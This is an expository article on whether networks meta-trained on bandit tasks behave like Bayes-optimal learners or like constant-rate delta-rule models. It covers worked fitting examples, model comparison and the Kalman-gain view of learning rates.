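# Bayes-optimal learners that look like simple learning-rate models: what a good fit says about the algorithm inside a transformer

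## Bandit tasks, learning in context and fitted learning-rate models

A neural network trained on thousands of related learning problems can often solve a new one from the examples in its input alone, with no change to its weights. Researchers describe what such a network does in two ways. One is as Bayesian reasoning, which starts from the range of problems seen in training and uses the rules of probability to update the odds with each new piece of evidence. The other is a much cruder rule from animal psychology, in which a running estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. Both descriptions seem to work, sometimes for the same network. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) on simple gambling tasks. They described its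 learned strategy as approximately Bayes-optimal, meaning close to the best any learner could do on such tasks, and then summarised its choices with a rule that has just two constant learning rates. But the descriptions are not equivalent, because in a game whose odds never change, a Bayesian should shift its estimate far less after the hundredth observation than after the first, while a fixed learning rate moves the estimate by the same fraction both times.

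### The two-armed bandit

Much of the evidence on this puzzle comes from bandit tasks with two slot machines ("one-armed bandit" is slang for a slot machine). Each machine pays out with its own probability, which the player does not know. On each trial, the player pulls one machine and sees only whether that machine paid. The goal is to win as often as possible over a limited number of trials. In the running example from *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), one machine pays on 20% of pulls and the other on 80%, over 1,000 trials.

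If the worse machine happens to pay on its first pull and the better one does not, a player who always picks the machine with the higher score so far may never try the better one again. A good player therefore gives up some immediate reward for information. Experimenters can also link the machines, so that one pays with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p and every pull gives information about both, or they can let the probabilities drift. These changes alter the ideal strategy, but a researcher can fit the same learning-rate model to a player's choices in every version.

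Language models can also do bandit tasks in text. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) give GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek the role of a space explorer who chooses between Planet X and Planet Y in search of gold. Each prompt lists every earlier trip and what it yielded. The model answers with one letter, then a program draws the reward and adds the result to the list for the next prompt.

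### Slow learning and fast learning

The language model's weights stay the same from one trip to the next, while the list gets longer. If its choices still improve, it has learned in context, which means it has adapted to the task from the examples or outcomes in its input. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out that with fixed weights, this adaptation must happen in the forward pass, the computation from input to output. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat improvement with a longer history as the mark of this kind of learning. They call it a hypothesis that the forward pass carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm, known or unknown.

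Language models pick up the ability while learning to predict text. Researchers can also produce it deliberately through meta-training, in which they train a network on many tasks from one distribution so that it learns how to learn new ones. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) did this with bandits. The network was recurrent, so it carried its memory forward in its own activity, whereas a transformer looks back over the whole history. Each training episode consisted of 100 pulls on a new pair of machines, with payout probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. At every step the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the trial number. Over 20,000 episodes, a standard reinforcement learning method adjusted the weights to increase total reward. The experimenters then fixed the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It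 still learned which machine to pull, but its performance fell to chance when they withheld the reward from its input.

So the network learns in two ways, at very different speeds. Slow learning changes its weights across thousands of episodes, while fast learning happens in its activity within an episode. Both can have a "learning rate", so the two rates are easy to confuse. In an experiment with drifting payouts, Wang and colleagues trained the weights with a learning rate of 0.001, while the best constant-rate learner for the bandit itself used a rate of 0.5. The 0.001 is a setting of the training software, whereas the 0.5 describes how far an estimate of a machine's value should move after one pull. Researchers who fit a learning-rate model to choices are trying to estimate the second kind of rate.

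The two processes need not share an algorithm either. The method that trained these weights relies on prediction errors, the differences between received and expected reward, but the trained network does not necessarily compute them when it plays. Wang and colleagues stress that the procedure a network learns can differ starkly from the one that trained it.

The type of slow learning still affects which algorithm the network learns. Moeini and colleagues separate training for reward, as in the bandit experiment, from supervised pretraining, where a network learns to predict the next action in recorded histories. Some of those histories show an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gradually improving at its task. Training a network to copy such a history pushes it toward resembling that algorithm, whether or not the algorithm is optimal.

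### The delta rule and its relatives

The learning-rate model began as a theory of conditioning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount the finding that did most to motivate it. Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicts an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it, and the rats learned little about the newcomer. The outcome was no longer a surprise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea that surprise drives learning into an equation, which for a bandit reads:

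new V = V + α × (r − V)

Here V is the estimated value of the machine just pulled, r is the reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α ranges from 0, where the estimate never changes, to 1, where it equals the last outcome. The other machine's value does not change. Many authors call this update the Rescorla-Wagner rule, or the delta rule for short.

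When the rule is applied repeatedly, a machine's latest outcome has weight α in the estimate, the one before has weight α(1 − α), the one before that has α(1 − α)², and so on. At α = 0.3, those weights are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.147. The estimate is an average in which older outcomes count less, and the learner doesn't keep track of how many pulls went into it. Bayesian updating can take the same form with a learning rate that changes as evidence builds up, so the substantive claim in most fits is that the rate is constant.

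A popular extension has one learning rate, α⁺, for positive prediction errors and another, α⁻, for negative ones. If α⁺ is larger, wins count for more than losses, and estimates drift upwards. For example, if α⁺ = 0.4, α⁻ = 0.1 and a machine pays out half the time, the estimate hovers around 0.8, where the upward and downward steps cancel on average. Psychologists call a larger fitted α⁺ for chosen options a positivity bias.

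Values alone do not make choices. The usual link is the softmax rule, which for two machines A and B gives

P(A) = exp(β × V_A) / (exp(β × V_A) + exp(β × V_B))

The parameter β is the inverse temperature, which sets how reliably the fitted model picks the machine with the higher estimated value. It is unrelated to the sampling temperature that a user sets on a language model. At β = 0, the model picks between the machines at random, whatever their values. If A's estimated value is 0.2 higher than B's, the model picks A 55% of the time with β = 1, 73% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 20.

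The delta rule has no notion of one event leading to another. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, extends it to sequences of states, such as positions in a maze or a board game. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. A state can now gain value because it leads somewhere good, even if it pays nothing itself. In a bandit where each pull is a complete task there is no next state, the middle term drops out, and what remains is r − V. In that setting "the network does temporal-difference learning" and "the network follows a delta rule" are the same claim.

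### Fitting a model to recorded choices

To fit the model, a researcher runs the delta rule over a record of a learner's choices and outcomes. At each trial, the model assigns a probability to the choice the learner actually made, then updates on the outcome the learner actually got. The likelihood is the product of those probabilities. Five trials are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, both values start at 0.5, with α = 0.3 and β = 4.

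| Trial | V_A | V_B | Choice | Probability of that choice | Outcome | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | A | 0.500 | win | +0.500 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.500 | A | 0.646 | loss | −0.650 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.500 | B | 0.545 | loss | −0.500 |
| 4 | 0.455 | 0.350 | A | 0.603 | win | +0.545 |
| 5 | 0.619 | 0.350 | A | 0.745 | win | +0.382 |

On trial 2, for instance, A leads by 0.15. Multiplied by β that is 0.6, and the softmax rule turns it into a probability of 0.646. The loss then pulls A's value down by 0.3 × 0.65, from 0.650 to 0.455. The five probabilities multiply to 0.079, against 0.031 for a coin flipper. (With long records the product becomes too small for a computer to handle well, so software adds up logarithms.)

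The next step is to search for better parameters. Doubling β to 8 raises the likelihood to 0.142. The choices on trials 2 to 5 were always for the machine with the higher value, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 0.5 as β increases. It can't exceed 0.5 because the model gives the first choice a probability of one half. The same is true for every learning rate α strictly between 0 and 1, so these choices can't be used to estimate α, even though the fit is excellent.

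Real records are longer, but a milder form of the problem persists. Wang, Ward and Zhang capped β at 5 when they fitted their language models, and the typical estimate was within 0.02 of the cap in all but one setting. They interpreted this as genuine rigidity in the language models' choices, but left open whether misspecification of the fitted model had pushed β there. The low learning rates in the same fits, between 0.09 and 0.33, therefore deserve some caution.

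*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad family of these fitting problems is not convex, so a search can settle on parameters that fit better than nearby values but not best overall. Wilson and Collins advise restarting the search from many random points. They also advise parameter recovery, which means simulating a learner with known parameters, fitting the model to its choices, and checking whether the fit returns the same parameters. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on a 300-trial bandit, using a choice rule that takes the higher-valued option and occasionally slips. The fit recovered learning rates from 0.1 to 0.3 well when slips were not too common. Above 0.5, the estimates depended mostly on the amount of noise.

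### Comparing models

A model with more parameters will nearly always fit better, so a comparison has to charge for them. The common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood) + k × ln(T)

with k the number of free parameters and T the number of choices. Lower is better, although some authors flip the sign. Despite the name, a good BIC score is no evidence that the learner is Bayesian. In the five-trial example the coin flipper has no parameters and scores 6.93. The delta rule at its best has a log-likelihood of ln(0.5), pays for two parameters, and scores 4.61. The delta rule wins.

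A third model, "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, with one parameter for occasional random choices. It also predicts trials 2 to 5 perfectly, and it scores 3.00, so the delta rule now loses on the same data. A comparison ranks only the models included in it, and there are infinitely many others, a problem Wilson and Collins call the elephant in the room.

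Ostwald and colleagues' study shows that the result of a model comparison can depend heavily on which models are included. Sixty people played ten blocks of a bandit with tied machines, and the researchers compared three models of their choices: a coin flipper, a constant-rate delta rule and a Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner scored best for 44 people and the delta rule for 16. If the comparison had included only the delta rule and the coin flipper, the delta rule would almost certainly have scored best for most of those 44 as well, since participants chose the better machine on 81% of trials. The scores of the delta rule and the Bayesian learner can also be close. When the researchers simulated Bayesian learners, they found that a slow delta rule could produce much the same choices, so the penalty for its extra parameter helped determine which model scored better. With 300 choices,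 that penalty is ln(300), or 5.7 points.

A similar limit applies to the bandit networks of Wang and colleagues. For the drifting task, they compared four delta-rule models of the network's choices, each with different free parameters. Adding a lapse rate, which allows for choices that the values do not explain, improved the fit, and they concluded that the network's algorithm was "not exactly Rescorla-Wagner". Because all four models were delta rules, the comparison could show that something was missing but could not identify a different kind of algorithm.

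The best-fitting model in a sensible set of candidates can still misdescribe the learner. Wilson and Collins describe a case from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a reinforcement learner on a task where the good and bad options swap places. A model that ignores reward and only repeats its recent choices fitted the simulated learner's choices better than win-stay, lose-shift did, because the learner also tended to repeat itself. The researchers found the flaw only when they ran the fitted model on the task by itself. Because it ignored reward, it could not respond to the swap and so could not reproduce the learner's reversal.

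## Why training on many tasks pushes a network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour

If a network was trained on many tasks, there is a reason to expect a Bayesian learner even before looking at its choices. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that training lowers a loss averaged over many tasks, and that the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is Bayesian. A flexible enough network, trained until it stops improving, comes close to that lowest loss, so it must predict much as a Bayesian would. It is a theorem that the Bayesian predictor is best, but Ortega and colleagues only assume that training finds it, and they call this assumption very strong.

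### The average over tasks

Bandits mix prediction with choice, so it is easier to start with a single slot machine and a network that only predicts whether the next pull will pay. As before, each training episode brings a new machine, whose payout probability θ comes from a distribution P(θ). The network never sees θ. After each pull it incurs a log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Training changes the weights so as to lower

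expected loss = Σ P(θ) × (expected loss on sequences from machine θ)

where the sum runs over all possible machines. In practice the software estimates this sum from the episodes it happens to draw.

Suppose that half the machines are good and pay on 80% of pulls, and the other half are bad and pay on 20%. In 1,000 episodes, about 400 of the 500 with a good machine open with a win, as do about 100 of the 500 with a bad one. A second win follows in about 320 of those 400 episodes and about 20 of those 100. So after an opening win, the next pull wins in about 340 cases out of 500, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because the opening win makes it 80% likely that the machine is good, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

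A network that learns only how often each outcome follows each history will therefore make the Bayesian prediction. The mix of machines in training serves as the prior, so nobody has to write one into the network. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered according to Bayes' rule.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

It remains to show that the log loss rewards exactly this frequency. Fix a history h, and let p be the share of episodes starting with h in which the next pull wins. If the network gives a win the probability q, its expected loss at that point is

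L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The derivative is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, and that point is a minimum. By the rules of probability,

p = Σ P(θ | h) × P(win | θ)

This is the posterior predictive, the average of the predictions that would be right for each possible machine, weighted by how probable that machine is given the history. In the example, predicting 0.68 after an opening win gives an average log loss of 0.627, compared with 0.667 for predicting 0.80 and 0.693 for predicting 0.50. The excess over the minimum loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal forecast and the actual one, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

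The ideal predictor doesn't know which machine it faces, but this adds little to its total loss in the long run. The probability it gives any sequence is at least P(θ) times the probability under the true machine θ, so its total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows θ by at most ln(1/P(θ)). With two equally likely machines, this limit is 0.69 for an episode of any length.

Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) give the general proof in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, trace it to the statistician John Aitchison in 1975, and apply the result to psychology. Researchers who practise "rational analysis" derive the optimal solution to a task and compare people's behaviour with it. Deriving that solution usually requires writing down a prior and doing a calculation that may be intractable, whereas meta-training needs only samples of the tasks. In their example, a biologist has measured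 three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm. If species' mean lengths are normally distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2, the best guess for the next insect is 13.8 cm, below the sample average of 14.3. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on simulated species, and its predictions closely resembled the exact Bayesian ones.

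### Memory states as sufficient statistics

When payout probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the posterior predictive takes a simple form:

P(win) = (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

The totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the past that keeps everything needed to compute the posterior. A network that reaches the lowest loss has to carry at least this much information from one step to the next.

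Ortega and colleagues drew the ideal predictor as a state machine, with one node for each pair of heads and tails totals and an arrow for each possible outcome. The nodes form a grid because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same node. They then trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network with a gated memory, on sequences of ten coin tosses. Its memory states, plotted in two dimensions, formed much the same grid.

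Nobody instructed the network to count. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes such a network as performing amortised Bayesian inference, meaning that training does the heavy computation in advance and the fixed weights then update a set of sufficient statistics held in the activations. A delta rule with a constant rate keeps a different summary, which depends on the order of outcomes. Starting from 0.5 with α = 0.3, it ends at 0.455 after a win and then a loss, and at 0.545 after a loss and then a win, whereas the formula above gives 0.5 for both orders.

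### Optimal beliefs and optimal choices

A bandit player needs more than good predictions. The counterpart of the posterior predictive is the Bayes-adaptive policy, the rule for choosing that earns the most reward on average over the task distribution. It satisfies a recursion:

value(n pulls left, beliefs) = max over machines of [expected reward now + expected value(n − 1 pulls left, updated beliefs)]

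The second term contains the value of information. Suppose the player knows that machine A pays 55% of the time, while B's payout probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its expected payout is 0.5. A is the best choice when one pull is left. With two pulls left, playing A twice earns 1.10 on average. Trying B first earns an average of 0.5 on that pull. If B pays, its expected payout rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it; otherwise the player switches to A. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or 1.108, so B is the better first choice.

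The player's beliefs about B are the same in both situations. The softmax rule in a standard learning-rate fit has no term for the number of pulls left, so when a player picks the lower-valued machine to learn about it, the fit must either treat the choice as noise or distort the estimated values to explain it.

A learner can also have ideal beliefs and still make less than ideal choices. In Thompson sampling, a player draws one possible state of the world from the posterior and picks the machine that would be best in that state. Ortega and colleagues show that a network learns this strategy if it is trained to predict the actions of an expert who already knows the payouts. Decision-pretrained transformers are based on the same idea. Such a network can predict the expert optimally and still lose reward. With one pull left in the example above, a Thompson sampler picks B 45% of the time, because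 that is the probability that B pays more than A.

Whether training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour also depends on the objective and the source of the training data. An agent trained to maximise expected reward is indifferent to risk, because only the average reward counts. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed how agents gained their training experience. For instance, if another agent in the training environment anticipates the learner's plans and helps them succeed, the learner becomes risk-seeking. These agents also meta-learned their strategies across tasks, but the strategies were not Bayes-optimal.

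### Testing the argument on small networks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known optimum. Ten were prediction tasks, with outcomes ranging from coin tosses to continuous quantities, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had freshly drawn parameters. The researchers trained ten LSTMs on each task, with layers 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits.

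For prediction, they gave the same observations to the network and to an exact Bayesian, then added up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts over the episode. Bandits called for another measure because several policies can be equally good. On the very first pull of two machines with the same prior, for example, either choice is optimal. So they compared total rewards. Their Bayesian bandit player used Gittins indices, which give each machine a single score that combines its estimated payout with the value of learning more about it. (Strictly, choosing the highest index is optimal for discounted games with no fixed end, so in a 20-step episode this yardstick may fall slightly short of the true optimum.)

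On both measures the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. They also stayed close when episodes ran to 30 steps, ten more than in training. Training runs that began with different random weights converged on much the same behaviour. The prediction result is the stronger of the two because few other rules would match the Bayesian forecast at every step, whereas two bandit players can earn similar amounts over 20 pulls while choosing rather differently.

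Mikulik and colleagues then examined the networks' internal states using the idea of simulation from computer science. One state machine simulates another if each state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that, given the same input, both machines produce the same output and move to states that still correspond. Networks with continuous memory will never match exactly, so the researchers tested for approximate simulation. They compressed each network's memory to as many dimensions as the Bayesian agent's statistics, trained a small neural network to translate the states, and measured the errors in the translated states and in the outputs those states produced.

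The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks very well, with small errors of both kinds, but in the other direction the output errors were no longer negligible. This is probably because the networks store more information than they need. In the Bayesian coin predictor, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads end in the same state, but a network may end in a different state for each. Translating from the network to the Bayesian predictor is easy because it merges two states into one, whereas translating back would require splitting one state into two. Merging the states wouldn't lower the network's training loss, since its predictions are equally good either way.

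The method may also have widened the gap. To place a translated Bayesian state inside a network, the researchers filled in the few main dimensions of its memory and set the rest to their averages. Those other dimensions held 3% to 12% of the variation in the trained networks' states, some of which may have affected the outputs.

In the bandit comparison, the states of untrained networks also translated into the Bayesian agent's states with little error, often about as little as after training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights maps almost every history to a different internal state. A translator could then recover the win and loss counts even without training the network. So a good match between states is weak evidence unless the outputs also match.

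### Where training misses the optimum

Binz and colleagues point out that the network must be able to represent the ideal predictor and that the training method must find it. They regard the first requirement as fairly unproblematic because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem that guarantees the second.

Real networks can still fall short of the optimum if they are too small or have too little memory. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that received only a limited window of recent steps, and performance was much worse when the window was short. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance, while on others performance levelled off. Binz and colleagues also review work by Ishita Dasgupta and others, who restricted a meta-trained network to a single hidden unit. It reproduced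 familiar human errors, including conservatism (changing one's mind too little in response to evidence) and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to prior probabilities). In a related experiment, limiting the number of bits needed to describe a network's weights led it to use rules of thumb, such as deciding based on a single feature. Training had pushed these networks as close to the optimum as their size allowed, and the remaining errors were systematic.

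Training can also get stuck. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) built a two-machine bandit. One machine always gives zero reward, and the other's average reward is drawn for each game from a normal distribution centred on −1. Trying the uncertain machine usually loses reward, and is worthwhile only if the machine is good and enough pulls remain to exploit it. The best strategy is either to explore it for a while or never to try it, depending on the spread of possible average rewards, the noise and the length of the game.

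Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, on a game close to the border between these two strategies, on the side where exploring was optimal. Some networks learned to explore, and others never pulled the uncertain machine. Further from the border, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. This suggests that the non-explorers had settled in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights brings more reward.

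On the other side of the border, a Bayes-optimal agent ignores the evidence and makes the same choice every time, so we cannot estimate a learning rate from its choices.

The derivation covers only histories that training can produce. Ortega and colleagues point out that on anything else, including longer sequences, accuracy depends on how well the network generalises. Even a network that generalised perfectly would still have the prior it learned in training. If a researcher trains a network on machines with fixed odds and tests it on machines whose odds drift, the network will keep shrinking its updates when it shouldn't, although it has learned exactly what its training rewarded.

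### Which prior the network acquires

Even within the training distribution, the Bayes-optimal prediction can be ambiguous, because training often uses a finite list of tasks. Suppose a program draws two machines' win probabilities from the even spread between 0 and 1, gets 20% and 80%, and trains a network on those two machines alone. After ten straight wins, a Bayesian whose prior contains only these machines will predict another win with probability 0.80, the highest its prior allows. A Bayesian whose prior is the even spread will predict 11/12, or about 0.92.

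Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorising and the generalising predictor. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classifying items, varying the number of distinct tasks and the length of training. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first came close to the generalising predictor, then drifted towards the memorising one as training went on.

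This is awkward for the simple version of the argument. The memorising predictor is the one that minimises the training loss, so a network that always went to the minimum would always memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the difference by a preference for simple solutions, which the data gradually overcome:

log odds of memorising over generalising = c × N^(1 − a) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (complexity cost of memorising)

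N is the number of training steps, and c and a are fitted constants. The complexity penalty outweighs the loss advantage early in training, when N is small, but not later. More training tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, which delays the switch to it, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more readily, as though their complexity penalty were smaller.

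To turn this into predictions, the researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data. A third fitted constant sets how heavily complexity counts. They then mixed the two predictors in the proportions the formula gives. With the three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the mixture closely reproduced the transformers' outputs. On average, R² was 0.97 for regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification.

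The fits are impressive, but both main candidates were Bayesian. The study is good evidence about which prior a transformer resembles, but it was not designed to test Bayesian updating against a learning-rate rule. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. That is reasonable, but it makes a network easier to classify as Bayesian, because a researcher who finds that it departs from one Bayesian model can look for another prior that fits. The claim that a network is Bayesian is therefore most informative when the task distribution fixes the prior in advance.

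### From designed tasks to text

Language models are pretrained without a list of tasks. They learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, extended the Bayesian account to this case by assuming that every document has a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a short biography, which tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer the concept from the text so far. The ideal prediction is again a posterior predictive, with concepts in place of slot machines. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses the same formula and lets the hidden variable be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a regression problem.

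Ortega and colleagues show that a learner with limited memory can meta-learn from one long stream of data, even if nobody marks where one task ends and the next begins. This works because the learner's memory keeps returning to the same state, and the stretches in between act as separate episodes. The drawback is that developers cannot easily control what it learns this way.

A further difficulty is that prompts look unlike ordinary documents. The list "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" jumps from a nationality to an unrelated name, which a biography would rarely do. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the right concept if each example provides more information about it than these unusual transitions obscure. The model's top answer then becomes the optimal one as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the model fits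 the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appeared in pretraining.

They tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from a mixture of five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the pretraining text had only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts that were new to the model. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a bandit with fixed odds, such sensitivity to order would be evidence against a Bayesian reading. It is less clear whether that holds here, because the ideal predictor of this text does not treat the examples in a prompt as independent, so their order can affect its predictions too.

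The same experiments show that pretraining loss only loosely constrains in-context learning. On the version with a 50-token vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81% of prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 96% correctly. Prompts are rare in the pretraining distribution, so a model can handle them badly with almost no increase in its average loss. The derivation constrains a network most on histories that occur often in training, and records of a hundred bandit pulls are probably rare in a language model's training data.

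Which behaviour is optimal also depends on the training objective. Wang and colleagues trained their bandit networks to earn reward. Pretraining on text is closer to copying recorded histories. If a prompt reads like the log of a human gambler, the ideal continuation is whatever that gambler would do next. If most gamblers in the training text followed something like a delta rule, a perfectly Bayesian predictor of that text would choose that way too. Developers then train chat models further with other objectives, which the argument about pretraining does not cover. When a model is asked to predict coin flips, it has no gambler's choices to imitate, but the ideal answer still depends on the kinds of coin-flip sequences that people write down.

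## When Bayesian updating is itself a learning-rate rule

Suppose a player reports an estimate of a machine's payout probability before and after each pull. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after the machine pays, the prediction error is 0.5 and the update is 0.1. The effective learning rate for that pull is the update divided by the error, or 0.2. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, call this the apparent learning rate and point out that it assumes nothing about how the learner computes. Nassar (2012), in *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*, calculates it for an optimal algorithm that has no simple delta-rule form, by finding the rate a delta rule would have needed on each trial to make the same update.

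A Bayesian therefore has learning rates too. Whether they stay constant from pull to pull depends on how the machine produces its rewards.

### Fixed odds

With fixed odds and a uniform prior, meaning that every payout probability starts out equally likely, the previous section's formula puts the Bayesian estimate after w wins in n pulls at

m = (w + 1) / (n + 2)

A further pull with reward r adds r to the wins and 1 to the pulls, and since w + 1 is the same as (n + 2) × m, the new estimate is

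m′ = ((n + 2) × m + r) / (n + 3) = m + (r − m) / (n + 3)

This is a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, derives the rate separately for wins and losses and gets the same expression both times. Four pulls show it at work:

| Pull | Estimate before | Outcome | Prediction error | Learning rate | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | win | +0.500 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
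| 2 | 0.667 | loss | −0.667 | 1/4 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | win | +0.500 | 1/5 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.600 | win | +0.400 | 1/6 | 0.667 |

Counting gives the same answer, since three wins in four pulls make (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.667. By the hundredth pull the rate is 1/102. A constant rate of 0.3 is slightly too low for the first pull and about thirty times too high for the hundredth. (When Godara fitted constant rates to the choices of a learner like this one, the fit showed a bias that the learner did not have.)

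Here n counts past observations of that machine. In the task Godara analyses most closely, players also see what the other machine would have paid, so both counts rise together. In an ordinary bandit, only the chosen machine's count rises. After ten pulls of A and two of B, the optimal rate for the next pull is 1/13 if the player picks A and 1/5 if the player picks B, so a single α can't be optimal for both machines, even on a single trial.

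The prior sets the starting learning rate. A learner who begins as if it had already seen ten wins and ten losses has a first learning rate of 1/21 instead of 1/3. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) derives the same pattern for a large class of distributions, including the Gaussian, when the prior has a matching mathematical form. In all these cases the learner can keep a running sum and divide it by a count that includes the weight of the prior. Each observation adds one to the count, and the learning rate is one divided by the new count.

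With other priors, the rate can depend on what happened as well as on how much the learner has seen. For any prior over a fixed payout probability θ, Bayes' rule gives

effective learning rate = (variance of the learner's belief about θ) / (m × (1 − m))

After a win, the estimate becomes the average of θ², divided by m. This is an increase of the variance of θ divided by m, and dividing that increase by the prediction error, 1 − m, gives the formula. A loss gives the same formula, so a Bayesian facing fixed odds has the same learning rate after a win as after a loss, whatever the prior. The denominator, m(1 − m), is the variance of the next outcome, so the learning rate is the share of that variance that comes from uncertainty about θ rather than from the machine's randomness.

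An optimal learning rate can rise even when a machine's payout probability never changes. In the previous section's example, half the machines pay on 80% of pulls and half on 20%. The formula gives a rate of 0.36 for the first pull and 0.26 for the second. After a win and a loss, the learner again assigns equal probability to both kinds of machine, so the rate returns to 0.36 for the third pull. After two wins, it would be 0.11.

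### Drifting rewards

Now suppose that a machine pays varying amounts of money, and that its average payout takes a small random step before each pull. The steps have variance v, and each payout varies around the current average with variance σ². If both kinds of variation are Gaussian and the learner knows v and σ², the optimal learner is the Kalman filter. Piray and Daw's *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* gives its equations. The filter stores an estimate m of the average payout and the variance w of that estimate.

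Each new step makes the old estimate less reliable, so the predicted variance before the next payout is P = w + v. When the payout o arrives, the filter averages it with the prediction, weighting each by one over its variance:

m′ = (m/P + o/σ²) / (1/P + 1/σ²) = m + k × (o − m), where k = P / (P + σ²)

The learning rate k is called the Kalman gain. As with fixed odds, it equals the learner's uncertainty about the average divided by the total variance of the next outcome. Observing the payout reduces the variance of the estimate to w′ = (1 − k) × P, and the next step adds v again.

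These two effects eventually balance. Setting (1 − k) × P + v equal to P gives k × P = v, or

P² − vP − vσ² = 0, so P = (v + √(v² + 4vσ²)) / 2

With a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 12, the square root is 7, so P settles at 4 and the gain settles at 4/16, or 0.25. Each payout then cuts the variance from 4 to 3, and the drift at each step raises it back to 4. From then on, the optimal estimate follows a delta rule with a constant learning rate of exactly 0.25.

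The learning rate, or gain, takes a few observations to settle. A learner who starts out very unsure, with a predicted variance of 100, has learning rates of 0.89, 0.49, 0.37, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.27 on its first six observations. If its first predicted variance is 4, the learning rate is constant from the start. In either case, the equations for the learning rate do not include the payouts, so a surprising payout produces a larger update but does not raise the learning rate.

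More drift raises the learning rate and more noise lowers it, as *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* emphasises. In the example, raising the noise variance from 12 to 30 lowers the settled rate from 1/4 to 1/6, while instead raising the drift variance from 1 to 6 lifts it to 1/2. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* gives a rule of thumb that, in noisy settings, the gain is roughly the standard deviation of the drift divided by that of the noise. For the original variances, the rule gives 0.29, fairly close to the exact 0.25.

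Only the ratio of the two variances matters, and we can work back to it from the settled rate:

v / σ² = k² / (1 − k)

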